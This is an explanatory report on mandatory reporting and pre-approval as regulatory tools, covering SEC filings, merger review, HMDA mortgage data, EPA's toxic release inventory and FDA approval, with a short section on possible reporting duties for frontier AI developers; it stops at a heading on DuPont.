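# Mandatory reporting and pre-approval as tools for governing powerful technologies, and what they suggest for AI developers

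## The basic tools of reporting and permission

Mandatory reporting and pre-approval are two legal tools for controlling companies whose products or activities can harm other people. Mandatory reporting, which lawyers usually call mandatory disclosure, requires a company to give specified information to a regulator, the public or both, but the company does not need permission to act. Pre-approval requires a company to get an agency's permission before it begins an activity. In the United States, companies that sell shares to the public are subject mainly to reporting duties, while companies that develop new medicines need approval to sell them. Both tools are now part of the debate over how to govern the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

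A company usually knows more about the dangers of its product than the regulator or the public does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and mandatory reporting and pre-approval both address it. A drug maker holds the results of its own trials, engineers at a chemical plant know what leaves the chimney, and a lender can see in its accounts which borrowers have stopped paying. The asymmetry matters more when other people bear much of the harm, as they often do, because the company then has a commercial reason to say little.

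The power to read documents does not by itself close this gap. *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* (Platt, 2024) recounts how William O. Douglas, a law professor who later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made this point in 1933 about a new federal law on share offerings. Douglas argued that officials could never know the internal affairs of thousands of companies well enough to judge the mass of facts in their filings, and that in the short time the law allowed they would catch flagrant abuses at best. Pre-approval has the same problem, since the officials who decide still rely largely on tests that the applicant ran. But they can withhold approval until they receive the facts, whereas officials who only receive reports have to look for missing facts while the product is already on sale.

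### Four tools, in order of power

A periodic report is due on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened. Companies listed on a stock exchange, for example, publish annual reports. Because the reports come at regular intervals and in much the same form, a reader can compare one year with the next and one company with another. The disadvantage is delay. If engineers find a fault in February, the agency may not learn of it until the following spring.

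An event report is due within a set time after a defined event, such as an accident or a breach of computer security. It reaches officials sooner than an annual summary does, often while they can still limit the harm, and so gives them somewhat more power. But the company has to notice the event and decide that it meets the legal definition, so an agency that receives no report cannot tell whether the company is safe or inattentive. Neither kind of report stops the company from doing anything. Officials who dislike what they read must use another power they hold, such as inspecting the plant, ordering a recall or suing.

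Under notice-and-wait review, a company must notify an agency and then wait a fixed time, during which the agency may object. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act applies this process to large mergers. The merging companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which share enforcement of federal competition law. They may not close the deal until the waiting period runs out or, as the FTC explains, the government ends it early. The wait is usually 30 days, but 15 for a cash tender offer (a public bid to buy a company's shares for cash) or a sale out of bankruptcy, according to the FTC (2024).

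Officials who want to know more about a merger can issue a "second request" for documents. The companies must then usually wait another 30 days after they have substantially complied, so the length of the review depends partly on how fast they hand over their papers. After that, the reviewing agency still cannot hold up the closing on its own authority. According to the FTC, it has to ask a federal district court for an injunction.

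Pre-approval gives the agency the most power of the four. The company has to wait for approval, however long that takes, and normally has to supply the evidence to justify it. Officials who have doubts can keep the product off the market by declining to approve it, without going to a judge.

The tools differ in what happens if the agency does nothing. Under a reporting requirement, the company carries on as before. Under notice-and-wait review, it can proceed once the waiting period ends, while under pre-approval it cannot proceed until the agency decides. An understaffed agency therefore lets weak proposals through under notice-and-wait review and delays good ones under pre-approval. The ranking of the tools by power is also only a rule of thumb, since a reporting duty with ruinous penalties for lying may constrain a company more than an approval that officials grant to nearly everyone.

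### Permission and publicity are separate questions

Rules on reporting and permission differ in whether a company needs permission, or at least has to wait, before it acts, and in whether the public sees what it files. These are separate questions, and real rules exist for all four combinations of answers. Discussions often treat the two as one, understandably, because the best-known reporting duty, that of listed companies, produces a public record that anyone can read, search and compare. That makes it easy to assume that reporting is always public and that companies ask for permission in private.

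| | The public can read the filing | The agency keeps the filing confidential |
|---|---|---|
| **The company may act without waiting** | Listed companies file annual reports with the SEC, which anyone can read. | Banks report suspected money laundering to the US Treasury and may not tell the customer. |
| **The company must wait for the agency** | A factory needs a Clean Water Act permit before it discharges waste into a river. The application and the permit are open to the public. | Merging companies notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and wait, usually for 30 days. |

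Federal law makes the whole premerger process nonpublic, according to the FTC's *Reporter Resources*, a page for journalists, and the public is notified only when the government ends a waiting period early. FTC staff will confirm an investigation in a few circumstances, such as when the companies have already confirmed it in an SEC filing. A public reporting duty under one law can therefore reveal a little about a confidential review under another.

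Lawmakers thus have to decide both whether a company must wait before going ahead, which determines who can stop the activity, and whether its filings are public, which determines who can react to it. Investors, neighbours, journalists and rival companies can read public filings and act on what they find. Only the agency's staff can do this with confidential filings, but a company may be franker with officials if competitors and would-be criminals cannot see its answers.

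### Brandeis and the choice of 1933

The classic American case for publicity comes from Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," wrote Brandeis (1913) in *Other People's Money*. Regulators and scholars have since applied the line far more widely, but Brandeis was writing about the commissions that investment banks took for selling shares and bonds. The banks that put together the steel trust, for example, had received securities worth $62.5 million in cash for a few weeks' work.

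Brandeis thought investors put up with such charges partly because the bankers controlled access to safe investments and partly because investors did not know the facts. He proposed that every circular and advertisement state the banker's commission in large type. He expected that investors would then refuse the worst offers and commissions would settle at a reasonable level without any official setting them. He pointed to London, where the public had recently bought only about a tenth of nine new issues worth some $136 million, and a newspaper had blamed the failure on resentment of underwriters' profits. This was weak evidence, since money was tight in London at the time and the explanation came from one newspaper.

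Brandeis thought the law should not fix bankers' profits, except in connection with railroads and public utilities, or stop investors from making bad bargains. His model was the federal food law, under which makers had to disclose ingredients but the government guaranteed neither quality nor price. He also insisted that filing with an official was not enough. Britain had tried something similar, and he blamed its failure partly on companies filing the statement only with a public official and partly on a loophole that let investors waive the protection. His scheme relied on investors to act on what was disclosed, so a confidential report would have been useless.

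Twenty years later, after the stock market crash of 1929, Congress had to choose between this idea and a form of pre-approval. Roosevelt (1933), in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, asked for a law that would put the burden of telling the whole truth on the seller. He warned that the government should do nothing that people might read as approving or guaranteeing an investment. His first bill fitted this warning poorly. Its drafter, Houston Thompson of the FTC, had modelled it on state "blue sky" laws, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, and many of those laws let state officials block offerings they judged unsound. The Senate passed a bill that would have let the federal government decide, on the merits of the business, which companies could sell securities.

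In the House, Representative Sam Rayburn asked for an alternative, and the request reached Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor and disciple of Brandeis. Frankfurter brought in two younger lawyers, James Landis and Benjamin Cohen, who drafted a disclosure bill that April. It became law on 27 May as the *Securities Act of 1933*, which gave its first purpose as providing "full and fair disclosure of the character of securities".

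Fear of a vast bureaucracy shaped the debate. Representative Wolverton told the House that if the government took responsibility for the worth of securities, it would need a huge bureau to appraise property, estimate the usefulness of patents and predict the output of every kind of enterprise. Even checking the figures seemed too big a job. In a Senate hearing that Platt describes, a senator asked whether government auditors might do it, and the accountants' witness replied that Washington would need more buildings to house them. Congress left the audits to independent accountants. The FTC, which administered the law for its first year, acted on Roosevelt's worry about endorsement by requiring every prospectus to state that registration did not mean approval.

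Besides requiring disclosure, the Act imposed a 20-day wait, which Platt argues the agency's staff soon turned into something close to a pre-approval requirement. The usual account of the Act as a clear win for disclosure is therefore a little too simple. Still, Congress had rejected the principle that officials should judge whether an investment was good.

Brandeis's remedy works only if readers can understand the disclosure and say no, or at least make trouble for the company. How well it applies to other products therefore depends on who gets hurt. An investor who reads the prospectus and buys a bad share loses their own money and had a chance to refuse. A family living downwind of a smelter has no such chance, and a patient can read the whole label without being able to tell whether the drug works.

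### Four agencies

The SEC has administered the securities laws since Congress created it in 1934. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, its mission is to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly and help companies raise capital, and it also oversees investment funds and their advisers. Its main tool is the public report, filed periodically or after a particular event, which gives investors what the SEC calls a "common pool of knowledge" for judging a company themselves.

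The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis, regulates mortgages, credit cards, debt collection and other financial services for households. It relies on reports, including loan-by-loan mortgage data that the public can see in edited form, and on confidential examinations of large banks and some other lenders. Banks generally do not need its approval to offer a new kind of loan.

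The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees pollution of air, water and land, as well as pesticides and industrial chemicals. It uses the widest mix of tools of the four agencies. Factories must report their toxic releases every year and certain spills immediately. Companies must register pesticides before selling them, and many discharges need a permit in advance, often from a state agency acting under federal law.

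The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, medical devices and most food. Its review of new drugs is the standard example of pre-approval. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has found it safe and effective for its intended use. After approval, the company must keep reporting to the FDA any harmful side effects that emerge in patients taking the drug.

### What an AI developer could report

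A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. US state laws such as California's SB 53 define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Computation is a rough measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

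A safety disclosure is a report on a model's risks, safeguards, tests or incidents. A capability disclosure is a report on what the model can do, including dangerous abilities that testers have found. For example, a report that a model can break into a well-defended computer network is a capability disclosure, while a report on the filters that block such requests, and how often users get around them, is a safety disclosure. The two overlap because judging whether a safeguard is strong enough requires knowing what the model could do without it. They may still need to go to different readers, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help an attacker as well as a regulator.

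Developers usually put both kinds of information in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, abilities and safeguards. They began publishing these cards before any state required safety reports from them. Like a listed company's annual report, a system card is public, and the company does not wait for anyone's approval. But the card comes out with a new model rather than on a fixed date.

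AI developers know far more about their models than regulators do. They hold the training data, the test results and the versions they never released, while outsiders often first encounter a model when it goes on sale. By then, the company may have been using it internally for months to write software or help with research. A reporting or approval rule that covers only release can therefore miss a period in which the model is already in use.

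## Who must report, what they report and how often

A reporting rule must specify which companies have to report, what information they must provide, when reports are due and which events require an extra report.

Congress and federal agencies set different reporting requirements in three American systems. Public companies file annual, quarterly and current reports with the SEC, on Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K. Mortgage lenders report every application and loan under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975, which the CFPB administers. Factories report to EPA's Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) what they do with toxic chemicals. Congress created the TRI in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

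| | SEC company reports | HMDA mortgage data | TRI chemical reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Companies that list securities, sell them to the public or pass a size test | Lenders with an office in a metropolitan area that make enough loans and, if they are banks, have enough assets | Factories and some other sites that pass tests of industry, staff and chemical quantity |
| **What they report** | Financial statements and a written account of the business | A row of fixed data fields for each application or loan | A form for each chemical, with the pounds released, treated and recycled |
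| **Regular deadline** | 60 to 90 days after the year ends for Form 10-K, and 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters for Form 10-Q | 1 March for the previous calendar year, with extra quarterly filings from the largest lenders | 1 July for the previous calendar year |
| **Extra report after an event** | Form 8-K, usually within four business days | None | None in TRI, but a separate law requires immediate notice of large spills |

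### The threshold

A company comes under the SEC's reporting rules if it lists securities on a stock exchange or registers securities for sale to the public. The rules also apply if it ends a financial year with more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not count as wealthy or professional investors. This second test counts shareholders because the law exists to protect them. A private company with billions of dollars in revenue but few shareholders may therefore not have to report publicly, even if its activities greatly affect other people.

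HMDA covers most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas. Before 1997, banks, savings associations and credit unions were exempt if their assets were $10 million or less, and the CFPB set the exemption at $59 million for 2026. To be covered, a lender must also have made at least 25 ordinary mortgages, or opened at least 200 credit lines secured on homes, in each of the two preceding years. These thresholds are low, and nearly 5,000 institutions reported in one recent year, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB raises HMDA exemption, mortgage escrow threshold*.

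A site must report to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) if it meets three conditions. It belongs to a covered industry, such as manufacturing, metal mining or electricity generation. It employs the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers. And during the calendar year it manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a chemical on EPA's list, or used more than 10,000 pounds of it in some other way.

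All of these tests use numbers already in a company's books, so managers can tell whether they must report before anyone has judged how dangerous the business is. The tests are easy to apply but rather crude, because ten thousand pounds of a mild irritant is far less hazardous than ten thousand pounds of a potent poison. EPA has dealt with this by setting far lower reporting thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living tissue, generally 100 pounds for lead and 10 pounds for mercury.

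### One factory's toluene

Suppose a furniture factory with 40 full-time workers sprays its chairs with lacquer. Furniture making counts as manufacturing, and 40 workers is above the minimum of ten. In one year, the factory buys 60,000 pounds of lacquer. Toluene, a solvent on EPA's list that can damage the nervous system, makes up 30% of that weight, or 18,000 pounds. The workers use another 2,000 pounds of pure toluene to clean the spray guns, for a total of 20,000 pounds.

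The limit depends on how the factory uses the toluene. Here it evaporates as the lacquer dries and never becomes part of the chair, so it counts as "otherwise used". The limit for that category is 10,000 pounds, so the factory must report. A factory that mixed the same 20,000 pounds into lacquer for sale would be processing the toluene, and would not have to report because the limit for processing is 25,000 pounds.

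The manager next has to work out where the toluene went. The used cleaning solvent, 2,000 pounds, left in drums for a recycling company. Fans above the spray booths drew 14,000 pounds of vapour into an incinerator that destroys 90% of what enters it. The remaining 4,000 pounds drifted out through doors and vents. On the full TRI form, Form R, the figures come out like this:

| Entry | Pounds | Where the number comes from |
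|---|---|---|
| Released to air through doors and vents | 4,000 | Purchases minus everything else in this table |
| Released to air from the stack | 1,400 | 10% of the 14,000 pounds that reached the incinerator |
| Treated on site | 12,600 | 90% of the same 14,000 pounds |
| Sent away for recycling | 2,000 | Shipping records |
| **Total** | **20,000** | Agrees with purchases |

The manager also reports any discharge to water or land (none in this case), the largest amount of toluene on the site at any one time, the previous year's totals, and forecasts for the next two years. The ratio of this year's production to last year's lets readers see whether releases fell because the factory became cleaner or because it made fewer chairs.

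Much of this is estimated. The law lets a factory use data it already has, or reasonable estimates where it has none, and does not require it to install new monitors. The factory only has to give a code for the method it used for each release figure. If the incinerator really destroys 80% of the vapour instead of 90%, the stack releases 2,800 pounds, twice what the form shows, but the columns on the form still add up. Reporting is also slow, since toluene that escapes on 2 January need not be reported until 1 July of the following year, 18 months later.

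### Fixed fields and materiality

Every factory fills in the same boxes on Form R, and HMDA works in much the same way. For each application, even one it refuses, a lender must report up to 48 data points, including the amount, the census tract, the applicant's income, race, ethnicity, sex and age, the interest rate and the outcome. A "3" in one column means that the lender refused the application, and a "1" in another means that the reason was too much debt for the applicant's income. A researcher can therefore compare how often two banks in the same county refused people with similar incomes and debts.

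The cost of reporting depends heavily on the lender's size. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC, 2026), which campaigns for fair lending and uses the data, cited CFPB estimates of $0.47 per application for large, highly automated lenders and $42 for small ones, in 2018 dollars. A small bank with 200 applications a year would therefore pay about $8,400. According to NCRC, the CFPB found no evidence that the duty to report had driven lenders out of the mortgage market. Since 2018, Congress has let most banks that make fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages a year leave out 26 of the 48 data points.

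Fixed fields can miss important information because they contain only what somebody thought to ask for. The 1975 law collected geographic data because Congress wanted to know which neighbourhoods lenders avoided. Congress added applicants' race, sex and income in 1989, only after evidence of discrimination that geographic data alone could not settle. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added credit scores and property values, again only after the harm, following a financial crisis in which risky mortgages had played a large part.

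Much of what companies report to the SEC depends on a looser test, materiality. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 1976 the Supreme Court described this as a substantial likelihood that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. In 1988 the Court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 10% chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $50 million, which would matter a great deal to a company that earns $100 million a year and hardly at all to one that earns $50 billion.

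There is no official percentage at which something becomes material. Accountants have long used 5% as a rule of thumb, but the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on it alone, because a smaller error may matter if it turns a loss into a profit.

The SEC's forms combine both approaches. The financial statements in Form 10-Q follow a standard accounting format with machine-readable tags, so they work much like fixed fields. The form also covers legal proceedings, material changes in the company's risks and managers' discussion of the results, according to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The annual Form 10-K is broader and contains audited accounts. Readers can compare two companies' sales to the dollar but will struggle to compare their descriptions of risk, because each company decides for itself what is worth describing.

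A rule that companies must report anything material can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the form was written, and it spares companies from reporting trivia. But it lets managers decide what is material, and they often have a reason to conclude that bad news is not important enough to report. Omissions are much easier to spot on a form with fixed fields, where a missing answer leaves an empty box, than in a written account.

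### When the filer's judgment starts the clock

Companies usually have four business days to file Form 8-K after certain events, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive. For most of these events, the starting date is obvious, such as the day a chief executive resigns.

A break-in to a computer network is harder to date this way, because it may take weeks to learn what the intruders took. So when the SEC added cyber incidents to the form in 2023, as Item 1.05, it set the four days to run from the company's decision that the incident is material. If engineers discover an intrusion on Monday 2 March and executives conclude on Friday 13 March that it is material, the report is due on Thursday 19 March, 17 days after the discovery. If they conclude that it is not material, the company does not have to report it under Item 1.05.

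The SEC anticipated that companies could abuse this, so it required them to make the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, but it did not set a number of days. An outsider who sees only the filing date cannot easily tell whether a company was slow to investigate or slow to admit what it found.

The report covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects on the company, but companies need not give technical details that would hamper their response. They can delay filing if the Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Companies subject to a federal communications rule on breaches of customer data may also delay filing for the period set in that rule, if they notify the SEC by the original due date.

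Early practice showed that companies could report too much as well as too little. In January 2024 Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that a Russian state-backed group had read some of its employees' emails, but said it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to materially affect its finances. That May, the director of the SEC division that oversees company filings asked companies to report attacks not yet determined to be material under a different item, so that investors would not assume every cyber filing meant a material attack.

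The duty to report a chemical spill depends instead on the amount spilled. If the furniture factory spills 1,000 pounds or more of toluene into the environment within 24 hours, it must immediately notify the National Response Center, a federal emergency line. Managers have to estimate the quantity, but they don't have to judge whether anyone would find the spill important. This kind of rule is easier to enforce and suits a hazard that people can weigh. Nobody has found an equally good unit for computer intrusions. Counting stolen records, for example, would miss an attack that shuts down a hospital's systems without taking any.

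### Four reports a year or two

The SEC has changed how often companies must report before. It has required annual reports since 1935. It added quarterly sales and revenue figures in 1946, dropped them in 1953, and introduced a half-yearly report, Form 9-K, in 1955. Form 9-K contained little more than a short income statement. In 1970 the SEC replaced it with a quarterly report, Form 10-Q. An internal review in 1969 had concluded that regular quarterly reports would be more useful than the irregular ones companies were then filing on Form 8-K.

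On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies go back to half-yearly reports. A company would tick a box on its annual report and then file one Form 10-S, covering six months, in place of three Forms 10-Q. It could not change this choice until its next annual report. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), Form 10-S would have the same contents as Form 10-Q and the same deadline of 40 or 45 days.

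Readers would wait longer for some information than the change from four reports to two may suggest. Suppose a company's sales collapse in July. Under the present rules, its third-quarter report is due by mid-November. On the half-yearly schedule, its August report would cover January to June, so July's figures need not appear until the annual report the following March. The company would still have to file Form 8-K for the events listed on that form, but a gradual fall in sales is not one of them.

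In the SEC's announcement of the change (2026), Chairman Paul Atkins said that rigid rules had kept companies and investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them. The SEC also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. *Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (Alquist and Lewis, 2026) puts the benefits that can be expressed in money at about $394 million a year, before subtracting any costs to investors. Divided equally among, say, 4,000 companies, that would be just under $100,000 each, a significant sum for a small company but very little for a large one.

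The other argument is that managers who must show results every three months neglect investments that take years to pay off, which is known as short-termism. Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025), a law firm's summary of the debate, says the Long-Term Stock Exchange petitioned the SEC for this reason to give companies the option of reporting every six months. Nasdaq, which had called the quarterly process "routine and redundant", also wanted the option. The summary also cites a 2018 article in which Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, and the investor Warren Buffett objected to forecasting each quarter's earnings but made clear that they did not oppose quarterly reports.

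Investors' groups mostly want to keep quarterly reporting. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, opposed the change in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026). Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported that bodies representing financial advisers and analysts expected wider information gaps and higher costs for clients. When the SEC asked the same question in 2018, investors generally defended quarterly reports and many companies favoured half-yearly ones, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. The SEC did not pursue the change at that time.

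The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR 2026), a research group, reviewed the academic literature and recommended keeping quarterly reports. It found that short-termism, if it exists, probably has several interacting causes that less frequent reporting may not address, and it expected companies to save very little. The small savings are plausible because lenders often require quarterly accounts in their loan contracts and analysts may go on expecting them, so a company that files half as many reports may still have to prepare most of the numbers. XBRL US (2026), which promotes the data standard behind the machine-readable tags, saw no evidence that the option to report less often would lead companies to go public.

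Two natural experiments gave different results. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) found that American companies that began reporting more often between 1950 and 1970 cut investment afterwards, which supports the worry about short-termism. Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 and stopped requiring them in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found no significant effect on investment from either change, and fewer than a tenth of the companies in their study had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015. The British case is more recent, but its quarterly statements could be brief and contain mostly words rather than figures, so dropping them was a smaller change than dropping Form 10-Q would be.

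If American companies behaved as the British ones did, most would keep reporting every quarter and the rule would change little. Among those that switched, a healthy small firm might do so to save money and a struggling one to delay bad news, and investors could not always tell the two apart. A choice of schedules also makes companies harder to compare. In *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, Persson (2026) raised this concern about a system with more options.

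Academics disagree about the SEC's proposal to let companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), a group of researchers who study company filings broadly supported an optional half-yearly report rather than a mandatory one. Four professors at the Wharton business school thought the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Their views appeared on 24 November in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which still described the rule as a proposal. Form 10-Q remains compulsory until the SEC adopts a final version.

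### Three duties under pressure

The quarterly schedule lasted 56 years partly because nobody at the SEC chose to change it. Congress allowed the agency to require quarterly reports but didn't oblige it to. Three other reporting duties were also under pressure in late 2026, and how they have fared depends a good deal on how much of each Congress wrote into law.

EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected emissions figures since 2010 and covers more than 8,000 large industrial sites. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end the reporting requirement for nearly all of them. EPA had not finalized the repeal by late 2026, so the requirement was still law, but it had twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first from March to October 2026 and then, on 14 October, to 10 March 2027. EPA said that it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its electronic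 reporting system was not ready. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements* (2026) notes that two environmental groups sued on 22 October over the second delay.

Some companies that must report have asked EPA to keep the programme, at least in part. They use the figures to satisfy foreign governments and to show customers that their products are low in carbon, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). At least nine state programmes also use parts of the federal rules. New Jersey's rules for gas utilities refer to the federal methods without specifying a version, so a repeal could leave them referring to methods that no longer exist. California would be unaffected because it specified the dates of the versions it adopted.

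The small-business lending rule shows that a reporting requirement can be law for years without producing any data. In 2010, Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act required lenders to report applications for credit from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses. The CFPB did not propose a rule until October 2021. It issued a final one in 2023, but lenders sued and courts blocked it before it took effect. In May 2026, with those lawsuits still pending, the CFPB replaced it with a much narrower rule. Lenders must comply from 1 January 2028, more than 17 years after Congress passed the requirement.

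| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Loans a year that bring a lender in** | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Largest annual revenue of a "small business"** | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Price of the loan and reasons for refusal** | Lenders report them | Lenders do not report them |
| **Merchant cash advances and farm loans** | In | Out |

These details come from National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). The loan threshold probably matters most. NCRC's *CFPB Section 1071 Final Rule A Massive Step Backward* (2026) calculated that the number of banks covered would fall from between 1,700 and 1,900 to about 170, or 3.6% of all banks. The CFPB expects the lower revenue limit to still cover 92 to 93% of small businesses, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed-Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026).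 Both figures can be right because the first counts lenders and the second counts potential borrowers. Neither measures the share of loan applications the data will include, which users of the data would most want to know.

The CFPB defended the cuts by pointing out that HMDA began small and grew over decades, and argued that a modest start would produce better data and disrupt lending less. Silver (2026), in *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB's Section 1071 Rule of 2026*, replied that HMDA started small in 1975 because computers were primitive, and that lenders can now build on fifty years of experience with mortgage data. Silver is more convincing on technology. But the 2023 rule was ambitious and produced no data, which gives some support to the CFPB's caution, even though the lawsuits were partly about other issues, such as the CFPB's funding.

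HMDA itself was much more secure. In March 2026 the White House told the CFPB, in *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, to consider raising the asset threshold to exempt more small banks. But the existing duty continued. The filing instructions for 2027 data came out as usual in November 2026, with a deadline of 1 March 2028, according to National Law Review's *Filing Instructions Guide for 2027 HMDA Data Submission is Released* (2026).

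Reporting requirements set by Congress have proved harder to remove than those added by agencies. In the small-business rule, the CFPB kept the data points listed in the statute and dropped most of those it had added. EPA argues that no statute requires most of the greenhouse gas programme. It would keep the part covering certain oil and gas operations, which Congress addressed in 2022, but would suspend reporting there until 2034. Three cases under a single administration are limited evidence for a general pattern, and section 1071 shows that a statute has little effect until an agency specifies what to report and how.

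Agencies can also shrink a reporting duty without abolishing it, for example by raising a threshold, deleting a column or moving a deadline. Each of these changes attracts less notice than a repeal. A law that fixes only the principle of reporting allows all of them. But if the law fixes every detail, the form cannot change until Congress amends the law, which took 14 years the first time for HMDA and 21 the second.

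## How agencies check, publish and withhold reports

After a company files a report, the agency has to decide how far to trust it and who else may read it. No agency can check everything it receives, so each relies on a mix of signatures, outside auditors, software and its own staff.

### Signatures, auditors and SEC staff

Congress tightened the checks on company accounts in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each sign every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in internal controls, the procedures that stop staff from recording false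 or mistaken figures. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $5 million.

A signature makes it harder for a chief executive to blame subordinates, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. The first chief executive they charged with false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

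An independent accounting firm audits a company's annual accounts. The auditors test a sample of transactions, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. At larger companies they also assess the internal controls. They review quarterly accounts less thoroughly and give no opinion on the company's description of its risks. The company pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Congress tried to limit this conflict by barring auditors from selling many other services to the same client, giving the choice of auditor to independent directors, and creating a board to inspect audit firms.

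SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, a minimum Congress set in 2002. They write to the company with questions, typically asking it to explain an accounting choice or expand a vague passage. The company replies and sometimes has to amend the filing. The SEC later publishes the letters. The staff read documents but don't visit the company or inspect its ledgers, so they may notice that two passages contradict each other but will probably miss a lie that the company tells consistently.

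### Software and estimates

Software does most of the checking of mortgage data. When a lender uploads its HMDA file, the system rejects it if a date is in the wrong format or a column contains an impossible code, such as a 9 where only 1 to 8 are allowed. If an entry is possible but odd, such as a very large loan to someone with a tiny income, the lender must correct or confirm it. The system also checks the whole file for strange patterns, such as a very high share of withdrawn applications. An officer of the lender then certifies the data, and bank examiners may later compare a sample of rows with the original loan files.

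These tests catch slips well, but a plausible false answer can pass them. For example, applicants may decline to state their race, and the form has a code for that. In 2023 the CFPB fined Bank of America $12 million after finding that hundreds of its loan officers had recorded refusals without asking applicants the question. Each row contained a valid code, and the rows looked suspicious only as a group, because these officers had recorded a refusal from every applicant for at least three months.

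EPA accepts estimates of toxic releases, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have examined how to judge them. An auditor can use measured amounts to repeat the kind of subtraction that the furniture factory used for its toluene. The method is unreliable when the difference is small compared with the total. Suppose a plant buys 1,000,000 pounds of a solvent, ships 990,000 pounds in its products and reports a release of 10,000 pounds. If the scale that weighed the products reads 1% too high, the true release is nearly 20,000 pounds.

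EPA looks for suspicious figures and telephones the plants that sent them. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, many of the calls go to plants with the largest changes since the previous year, the largest releases to air or water, or the highest risk scores. An earlier EPA list also included plants that kept large amounts of a volatile chemical on site but reported little escaping into the air, and plants that had given different figures to other EPA programmes. But a plant whose estimate is too low by the same proportion every year may never get a call, because the error doesn't cause a change from one year to the next.

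Some factories don't report at all. An enforcement programme in Minnesota found many of them, but they tended to be small polluters, so adding their releases barely changed the totals.

### Reported and measured pollution

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that companies reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors. If the plants in an area really halve their emissions of a chemical, the air nearby should usually contain less of it. Companies had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always show a similar fall.

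The study also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. This is because a release has to double to go from 1,000 to 2,000 pounds, but grow by only a ninth to go from 9,000 to 10,000. Where the monitors' readings for a chemical followed this kind of declining pattern, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the companies' figures to follow it too. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, gave particular cause for doubt.

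Neither comparison can prove that a particular plant lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from cars, small businesses and plants upwind, and honest rounding can disturb the pattern of digits. Still, a reported 50% cut may not be real, which matters for any study that uses these reports to judge whether publicity reduces pollution.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

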